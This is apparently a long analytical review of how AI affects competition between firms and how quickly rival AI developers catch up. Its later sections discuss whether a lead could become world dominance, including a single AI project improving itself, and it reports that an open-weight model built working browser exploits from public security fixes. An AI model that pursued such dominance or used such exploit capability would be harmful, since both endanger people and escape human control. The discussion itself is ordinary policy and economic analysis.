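Which firms benefit also seems to depend on the kind of AI. Firooz and colleagues describe research by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, who found that cheaper computing, such as Amazon's cloud service, favoured large firms with plenty of data, while the methods behind modern language models, which make raw data easier to process, helped smaller firms. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) dates adoption from when a firm installed an AI product, which is a closer measure of buying AI than hiring specialists is. Adopters went on to patent more than other firms, and the effect was not concentrated among larger firms.

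AI has also made it easier to start a firm. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) used the registration records of 12.8 million new Chinese firms and found that more people started businesses after ChatGPT's release, especially where AI skills were plentiful. Small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the whole increase. But starting a firm is much easier than overtaking an established one. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that many of the extra solo ventures were short-lived, while teams used AI to improve the quality of their products.

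### The same adviser for strong and weak businesses

Adoption figures don't show whether two firms with the same AI get the same benefit from it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested this with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included fast-food joints, poultry farms and cybercafes. The researchers gave a random half of them a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, whose instructions were suited to small Kenyan firms. The others received a standard business guide, so that both groups would feel they had been helped. The researchers measured revenue and profit three times before the experiment and four times in the two months after it began.

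On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But revenue and profit fell by nearly 10% among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, and rose by about 15% among the stronger half. The stronger half's gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two halves is more certain, and the researchers had planned that comparison in advance.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Otis and colleagues initially thought that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems, but the published version rejects this explanation.

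*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes how business owners used suggestions from an AI adviser. The adviser gave everyone some generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or advertising more, and some tailored to their business. Weaker owners more often followed the generic ones, which cut their margins and raised their costs without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their situation. For example, one cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

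This fits Barney's argument quite well. Anyone can ask a model for advice, and if every car wash in a town follows its suggestion to lower prices, none gains an advantage. Knowing which suggestion will work with one's own customers is much harder to buy. But the experiment covered businesses of many kinds across Kenya, so it doesn't show what happens when direct competitors all use the same model. GPT-4 is also far weaker than today's models, and a better model might gather more information about the business and leave out the bad ideas itself.

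### Why workers can converge while firms diverge

Studies of individual workers usually find the opposite pattern. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research, reports that AI tends to raise productivity most among less skilled people and non-native speakers. In most of these studies, people did a well-defined task, such as writing an advert or answering a customer. A weak writer can get most of the benefit by sending the model's draft almost unchanged, while a good writer has less to gain.

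Firms with the same AI still have to decide which problems to work on and which of its answers to trust. Managers make many of these decisions for everyone in the firm, so good decisions can help the weakest workers catch up with their colleagues while the whole firm pulls ahead of its rivals.

In a hypothetical example, two call centres buy the same AI. At each, half the staff resolve six calls an hour and the other half resolve ten, for an average of eight. The first centre gives the AI accurate information about its products, and its weaker staff now resolve nine calls and its stronger staff eleven, for an average of ten. The second centre connects the AI to an out-of-date manual, and its staff resolve no more calls than before. The gap between workers at the first centre has halved from four calls to two, but that centre now averages two more calls an hour than the second.

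The second centre can close that gap by updating its manual, so the advantage lasts only if good management is hard to copy. AI could also make firms more alike by bringing weak staff close to the level of strong ones. A company that used to win by hiring the best people would then lose part of its lead.

### Know-how that nobody can write down

Barney thought that some resources are hard to copy because nobody fully understands how they work, sometimes not even the firm that has them. Zeiss's method for making mirrors is a good example. According to Noahpinion, if one of the mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high, and a rival can't learn the method by hiring a few employees or stealing a blueprint.

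This kind of *tacit knowledge* is one of the strongest candidates for what will still separate firms with the same AI. But Smith suggests that AI could record it, which would make it less of an advantage. Smith's example is refining rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades collecting small chemical tricks that make the process cheap. An American refiner could put sensors throughout its plant and have workers wear smart glasses and gloves that record what they do. AI would search the data for possible small improvements, workers would try them, and the next round would build on the ones that worked.

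The American firm would learn from its own experiments, so it wouldn't need access to the Chinese plants. The Chinese refiners could do the same, and they would start from a better process. Who gains more depends on how much room for improvement is left. Suppose the leader wastes 10% of the metal and the follower wastes 30%, and each round of AI-guided experiments halves the waste at both plants. After three rounds, the leader wastes 1.25% and the follower 3.75%. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 2.5, because neither can recover more than 100% of the metal. In work without that kind of limit, such as designing new products, the leader could use the same method to stay ahead.

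Smith offers this as a possibility and has no data on how quickly it would work. Smith adds that customers would benefit from more equal competition, but that firms might spend less on developing better methods if rivals could soon match them.

### When everyone can write a good application

Competitors also need to show how good they are, and AI can make this harder without changing anyone's ability. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that an activity can be a *signal* of quality if it is harder for weak candidates than for strong ones. Suppose a good programmer needs five minutes to write a proposal tailored to a job, and a weak one needs an hour. If the improved chance of getting the job is worth half an hour's work, only the good programmer will write one, so the employer can recognise good programmers by their tailored proposals. If AI lets both write one in a minute, both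 will do it, and the employer can't tell them apart from their proposals.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. They studied 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they responded to the job's details. Proposals almost identical to another by the same freelancer got no marks for tailoring.

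Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals, and those who wrote them were more likely to finish the job successfully if hired. Employers were willing to pay more for tailored proposals. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250.

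| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as one extra point | $9.20 | $3.30 |

The second-period scores and price cuts cover jobs posted after late March 2024. The price cuts come from Galdin and Silbert's estimates of what employers chose. Proposals improved, but each extra point was worth only about a third as much as before. A higher score also stopped predicting whether the freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better ones had taken less time.

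Galdin and Silbert then simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. The most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is partly because better freelancers tend to charge more, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers can compare little except price. Average wages fell by 5%. This is an extreme case, since real employers still gave some weight to proposals in 2024. The simulation also excluded any effect of AI on how well people do the work.

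A second study, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), used the April 2023 launch of the website's AI tool and examined 5.8 million applications from that year. Only freelancers with certain paid memberships could use the tool. Access to the tool made cover letters more tailored, especially for people who had previously written generic ones. It may also have raised their chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, but this result was not robust.

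Across the whole market, the link between tailoring a letter and hearing back from an employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't be sure who had used it, so people who wrote their own letters gained less from tailoring them. Employers who had hired before changed their behaviour more than those who had not.

Employers began relying more on things AI couldn't easily produce. The link between a freelancer's reputation on the website and the chance of hearing back grew by 22%. This protects established freelancers and makes it harder for good newcomers to get a first job. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of people hired, wages or the share of jobs completed. Those measures could stay the same even if different people were getting the jobs, and the study covered only about five months after the launch.

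### Papers as signals

Researchers have a similar problem, because universities judge them largely by their papers. The committee for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, believes AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). In response, the committee limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions with their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. It still allows authors and reviewers to use AI.

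These rules give authors a reason to be selective again. An author with ten AI-written papers can submit only five, and colleagues will see any weak ones. The video comes closer to testing the author, since it is hard to explain a proof without understanding it. Despite the limits, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as recent editions had received.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, is limiting submissions from groups of authors that don't include a reviewer. The previous year, its organisers rejected a quarter of such papers without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. But the organisers say many of these papers were excellent, so a rule based on who the authors are will exclude some good work.

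Hiring committees face the same difficulty when they compare candidates' publications. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty. The group wants committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Under this rule, a fourth paper helps a candidate only if it is better than one of the other three.

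An hour of questions can reveal a lot about whether someone understands a proof, but a committee with several hundred applicants can question only a few of them for that long. If it can't rely on papers to choose those few, it may give more weight to references and to where the candidates studied, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation.

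## How quickly do rivals catch up with the leading AI developers?

The sceptics assume that the leader's rivals soon get comparable AI, and among the top American developers this has nearly happened. The research group Epoch AI combines many separate tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October 2026, and that Google was closer to the top than it had been since February. Developers with less money trail by roughly three to eight months, depending on who measures and how.

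### A more crowded leaderboard

LM Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to calculate an Elo rating for each model. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen used the ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

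From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61%, and over the 50th by 66%. If the 10th model had started 100 points behind, it would now be 47 behind, and voters would prefer the leader's answer 57% of the time instead of 64%. One developer can hold several of the top places, so Raman and colleagues also counted the developers with a model within 100 points of the leader. That number rose 2.4-fold.

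Some of this narrowing would happen even if no rival became better at catching up. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and the tenth-best developer in a large field is usually closer to the leader than the tenth-best in a small one. The leader now has more near-equals, but that alone doesn't show that any particular rival has gained on it.

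A second test in the leaderboard study followed 12 developers from one release to the next. For every extra 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next model improved by an extra 4.8 points in that category, a catch-up coefficient of 0.48. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. Raman and colleagues checked whether this was only because a model that scores badly by chance tends to be followed by one that scores better, and found that noise alone could not explain the result. The effect was largest among the weaker models, so it is less informative about the race for first place.

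Developers still differ in what they do well. The researchers adjusted for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty to measure what each developer was relatively good at. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed relatively strong or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere, for instance, stayed relatively strong in creative writing. A buyer who needs one skill may therefore have fewer close substitutes than the overall ranking suggests. These differences between developers grew at first and later shrank.

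Customers have also spread across more developers. Raman and colleagues measured this on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. They used the "effective number" of developers, which is four if four developers have equal shares of the traffic and close to one if a single developer has nearly all of it. This number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of the leader took 70% of the traffic, so customers were mostly choosing among models of similar quality rather than much weaker ones. However, OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and most people who use Claude reach it some other way.

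Even more developers are competitive when price is considered. The OECD counts how many developers offer the best available model at some price, and finds that the number rose from two to eight in three years. A typical model stays the best at its price for only a few months.

### When would the gap close completely?

Raman and colleagues also worked out a condition under which every gap eventually disappears. Let $g^t$ list each developer's gap to the best model in each category at time *t*, and let $\Delta\theta^t$ list how much each developer then improves in each category. Gaps shrink to zero if extra investment brings ever smaller gains, falling towards nothing, and if for some fixed $\beta > 0$

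$$\langle g^t, \Delta\theta^t \rangle \ \ge\ \beta\, \lVert g^t \rVert^2$$

The left side is the sum of each gap times the improvement made there, so it is large when developers improve most where they are furthest behind.

Catching up is not enough on its own. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower who closes a fixed share of the gap each month still ends up a constant distance behind, because the leader's research keeps adding to the gap. The gap closes completely only if the leader's gains dwindle to nothing. (The measured coefficient of 0.48 is not such a share. It compares large gaps with small ones and doesn't mean that followers close 48% of each gap.)

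The leaders' progress has not slowed so far. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had advanced by 6 points a year. Each extra dollar may well bring a smaller gain, but developers keep spending more. This evidence suggests that followers will stay a fairly constant distance behind rather than catch up.

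### What votes on chat answers miss

Many people ask LM Arena questions that both models can answer well, so they vote based on tone or layout. Voters also judge individual answers rather than long pieces of work. A small difference in error rate is hard to notice in a short conversation, even though it determines how long a task a model can complete alone.

Harder tests show larger gaps. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, the model was 95 days behind the closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) on a general index. But two government bodies that test AI, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, found a much larger gap in hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, in which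 a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models' odds of success were nearly seven times higher. CAISI gives Kimi K3's hacking ability a wider margin of error than that of other models because the estimate rests on this one benchmark of 41 tasks.

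In later comparisons in the same field, the gap was smaller. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on security tasks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

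A model can trail the frontier and still be good enough to do harm. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, to find the flaws they fixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it produced working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The existence of a better model elsewhere did not protect users of those releases.

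### How many months behind?

For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI measured the lag as follows:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest index score on that day.
2. Look back for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than it.
3. Count the time since that date.

The lag averaged four months, but this figure depends on a lenient test for catching up. Epoch resampled the benchmark results to estimate the uncertainty in the scores, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. The average gap of 8 points supports the longer figure, because the frontier improves by 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to gain 8 points.

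Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that it says developers could not have trained on, and found that the model was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July 2026, CAISI judged the next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

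Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish with a 50% success rate, measured in the time a person would need. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} = 1.74$ times as long as open models can.

| Source | Who trails | Basis | Lag |
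|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese models | Index of many tests | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Digital Watch, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open-weight models | Index of many tests | 4 months (6 if scores must match) |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Open-weight models | Security tasks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
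| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight models | Security tasks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Index of many tests | 3 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | Index of many tests | 6 months |

The rows for Chinese models and open-weight models mostly describe the same developers, because the best open-weight models have come from China. Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the choice of test. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune the models more for public benchmarks. That would help explain why CAISI, which included private tests, found one of the longest lags.

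The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the day the first closed model with an equal score went on sale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when its weights came out, and 93 days behind 29 days later. The lag grows by a day each day until the next open-weight release cuts it.

Several people have seen the gap between open and closed models shrinking towards zero, but extrapolations of this trend deserve suspicion. In Mozilla's data, the length of the tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models, and the two would be level in about eleven months if this continued. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the date seriously,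 because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. When the date came, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Mozilla had put the gap for the best open model at three points in September, but the index changes its tests between versions, so the two figures may not be comparable.

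All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from a forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two gaps are equal only if the follower keeps advancing at the pace the leader once did. Even a lag that stays constant in months could matter more if progress speeds up.

### How followers keep up with less compute

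Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay examines how developers with a tenth of the compute stay within months of the frontier. It evaluates each explanation by whether the method helps followers more than leaders, because a method that doubles the efficiency of everyone's compute leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

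Published research and imitation help followers catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several rivals built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute. Knowing that a method works saves a follower from exploring the alternatives. But leaders also read followers' papers and can inspect their open weights. Even a follower who learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep making progress during that time.

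Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. Staff also move from rivals to the leaders, which pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Followers benefit most clearly from training on a rival's outputs. A developer sends a large number of questions to a leading model and trains its own model on the answers, a practice loosely called *distillation*. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Larger models retain more of the original's ability. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 62% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-R1 itself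 and 34% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, an easier test, even the smallest of these models scored 84%.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Reasoning in particular still seems to require a developer to run its own large-scale training by trial and error. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. The committee was arguing for penalties on such extraction. If it is even partly right, a lag of a few months depends partly on access to the leaders' models, and followers would fall further behind if the leaders cut off that access.

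As compute gets cheaper, more people can afford any given level of AI ability. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Leading developers also benefit from cheaper compute, so it does not necessarily narrow their lead.

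Followers make a business decision about whether to share their own progress, and they can reverse it. In 2024 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models, but the company later backed away from releasing its best ones. The Chinese company Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success.

### What holds followers back

Chips are the main obstacle for Chinese developers. American export controls restrict which chips they can buy, and China's own chipmakers are behind. This limits the computing capacity of Chinese data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

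Chinese developers have partly avoided the controls by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a possible lag of up to nine months for Chinese models.

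Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a developer is 64 days behind on release day, as Moonshot was in November, and no other open-weight developer releases a better model in the meantime. Just before its next release, it will be about 8 months behind if it releases every six months, and about 14 months behind if it releases once a year.

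The cost of training keeps most other firms and countries from competing with the leading AI developers. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and a firm that enters the market and fails can't recover the high costs of developing a model. The OECD also warns that the most capable developers may offer their best models only to selected customers.

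Better security slows followers. If a leader can detect accounts that are harvesting its model's answers, distillation gets harder. If it protects its weights from theft, rivals have to pay for their own training, whereas a rival that stole the weights would have the leader's model immediately and need only the hardware to run it.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

Every estimate in the table compares publicly available models, a limitation that both Epoch AI and Raschka acknowledge. Developers finish models before they release them, and they keep some private for safety, profit or secrecy. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and starts selling it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in July. The lag between the public models is three months, but the company had the ability six months before anyone could download it. The rival may have unreleased models too, so public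 scores could overstate or understate the gap between two developers. For a firm that can only rent or download AI, developers' unreleased models always add to the gap.

Anthropic's recent decisions could make that addition larger. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. During the pause, Anthropic can keep using models that its customers and competitors cannot buy, and followers cannot train on those models' answers. If Anthropic's newest public model stays the same, open-weight models will appear to gain on the company in public rankings even while its private lead over them grows.

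Amodei also announced steps that work against a private lead. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Other leading developers can use that time to narrow the gap. They can also keep selling their own best models, so Anthropic's advantage over outsiders is only the margin by which its unreleased model beats the best one on sale elsewhere.

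### Two proofs on the same day

People sometimes learn about unreleased AI systems from what those systems produce. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts that keep the work manageable for large grids. The theorem establishes that the permanent has no such shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both companies also supplied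 versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

This is good evidence that at least two developers have AI capable of first-rate mathematics. Nobody had solved this problem in over forty years, so the rivals don't look equal here just because the question was easy.

The coincidence is much weaker evidence of how close the two developers are. Either company could have had its proof for weeks and published when it heard about the other's. One system may have needed far more compute or human guidance. A proof is also a pass-or-fail test, so two systems that both pass can differ greatly in ability. Shared successes attract attention, while problems that only one system can solve, or that one tried and failed to solve, may never become public. A better test would be to give both systems the same hundred open problems and the same budget, and count how many each one solved alone.

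## Can a small lead in AI grow into dominance?

The leading AI developers are only months apart, but how much a lead of a few months matters depends on how AI improves. Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability exactly three months after the leader. The table shows how many times more capable the leader is under three patterns of growth, as a date *T* approaches.

| | 12 months before *T* | 3 months before *T* | 1 month before *T* |
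|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every six months | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Accelerating growth, as 1/(*T* − *t*) | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Levelling off below a ceiling | 1.71 | 1.10 | 1.07 |

With steady doubling, a three-month lead is half a doubling period, so the leader stays √2, or about 1.41, times as capable as the follower while the pattern lasts. With accelerating growth, capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date. If the leader has *s* months left before *T*, the leader is at 1/*s* and the follower at 1/(*s* + 3), so their ratio is 1 + 3/*s*. In the last row, the leader starts at 50 and halves the remaining distance to a ceiling of 100 every six months. The ratio tends to 1 because both approach the same ceiling.

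In a ratio-form contest with *r* = 1, a leader 1.41 times as capable as its rival wins 59% of the time, and one four times as capable wins 80%. A three-month lag could therefore be a modest handicap one year and a severe one the next, even though the follower is working just as well as before.

Each pattern makes a different assumption about the returns to AI research. Suppose AI does all the research, and write its rate of improvement as

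$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC^p$$

where *C* is capability, *k* is a constant and *p* measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. Steady doubling means *p* = 1, so AI that is twice as good makes twice as much progress each month. The formula 1/(*T* − *t*) means *p* = 2. AI that is twice as good then makes four times as much progress, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The ratio between leader and follower grows whenever *p* is above 1. If *p* is below 1, capability can rise for ever and the ratio still tends to 1. With a ceiling, the returns to research eventually fall to nothing.

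Treating the lag as constant also assumes that the follower has about as much compute as the leader and repeats the leader's discoveries at the same speed. Copying would shorten the lag, and having fewer chips would lengthen it.

Growth can't keep accelerating all the way to *T*, when the formula gives infinite capability. Progress must slow at some point, and the follower would then have time to catch up. To gain lasting power, the leader has to use its temporary lead to do something its rivals can't later undo.

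### One project or the whole economy?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered whether the leading AI project would get a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination. His answer depended on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, a project a few months ahead will finish before its nearest rival begins. If it takes decades, many projects will make the transition at the same time. Bostrom thought a transition lasting months could produce either outcome. In past races for strategic technologies, the runner-up had usually been a few months to a few years behind.

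Six years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated the same issue on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself so quickly that its gains would stay inside the project that built it. He argued that a modest improvement in general intelligence had let humans take control of the planet, since human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzees' and similar in design.

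Hanson saw innovation as an accumulation of many small ideas from many people. Farming and industry both made the economy grow much faster, but no small group took over the world as a result, because others copied the new methods or traded with those who had them. Hanson expected AI developers to specialise and sell each other improvements. Yudkowsky doubted that they could, since a skill learned by one AI might be useless to another with a different design.

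On this last point, Hanson's view has held up better. Developers can transfer much of one model's ability to another by training the second on the first's answers, even if the two have different designs. The leading developers also use similar methods, and none has pulled far ahead. But they have not specialised as much as Hanson expected. Each sells a general system that can write code, prove theorems and help build its successor, and does not sell its best research methods. If AI comes to do most AI research, more of the improvement could stay inside the company that makes it, as Yudkowsky predicted.

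### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without threatening anybody, by growing until its economy is much larger than the rest of the world's. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, examines this possibility. At present, an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, an economy could also use its output to make more labour, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy got larger, although Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect this.

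Suppose an economy of size 1 initially grows at 10% a year and one of size 1.1 at 11%, and each growth rate rises in proportion to the economy's size. The larger economy is 1.8 times the size of the smaller after eight years and 11 times its size after nine. In this accelerating pattern, the larger economy follows the same path as the smaller one, about eleven months ahead.

If the United States had 25% of the world economy and all other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or group of allies therefore needs to start with more than half of the world's output. Forethought thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and by the essay's estimate a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The White House's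 *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) makes the same historical comparison and presents American dominance in AI as a government goal.

Cutting off trade would be very expensive at first because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The essay argues that a country expecting to double its output every year might accept the cost of cutting off trade.

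Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. An American AI could tell German workers how to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. American firms would compete to sell this help, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. To outgrow the rest of the world, the United States would have to stop its own firms from making these profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion.

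A single company would find it harder, though Davidson considers it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more machines, factories and other physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, as Davidson estimated it would just after AI matches people at all work, reaching $400 trillion would take almost nine years. The company would have to keep its monopoly throughout and prevent any government from intervening.

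A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first collected most of the rest would have resources that rivals could not match, however much their technology later improved. But other countries could claim their own share unless the leader kept them out.

### From better models to more compute

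A better model can also earn its developer money, which buys more compute for the next model. This produces a *compounding lead*, in which the rewards of being ahead make the lead grow. It can happen even if AI does no research.

In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Yukun Zhang and Tianyang Zhang model a market where customers compare AI systems before choosing one, so a developer's value depends on its distance from the leader. The leader attracts more customers, which brings it more revenue and usage data that rivals don't have. In their model, the outcome depends on how fast a developer learns from this data and how fast the data goes out of date. If learning is fast enough, equally good developers can't stay equal, and any small difference grows until one of them dominates the market.

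A simplified version of the revenue loop shows when a lead compounds. Suppose two developers are in the ratio *x*/*y* in capability, and customers divide their spending in the ratio (*x*/*y*)^*r*, where *r* is the decisiveness of the competition. Each developer spends all its revenue on compute for a new model, whose capability rises as compute to the power *a*. The new ratio is then

$$\left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^{ra}$$

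The lead grows if *ra* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose the leader is 10% ahead and *a* = 0.5, so that four times the compute makes a model twice as capable. If *r* = 4, the leader is 4.6 times as capable as its rival after four rounds. If *r* = 1, its lead shrinks to less than 1% over the same period. A lead is therefore more likely to grow when customers care a great deal about small differences in capability, and less likely to grow when returns to compute diminish quickly.

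Outside money weakens the loop in which a leader's revenue pays for better models, which then earn more revenue. Google can pay for new models from its advertising income, and investors may give a developer that is behind more money than its customers do. The number of developers close to the leader is growing, which suggests that revenue has not yet allowed one developer to pull far ahead.

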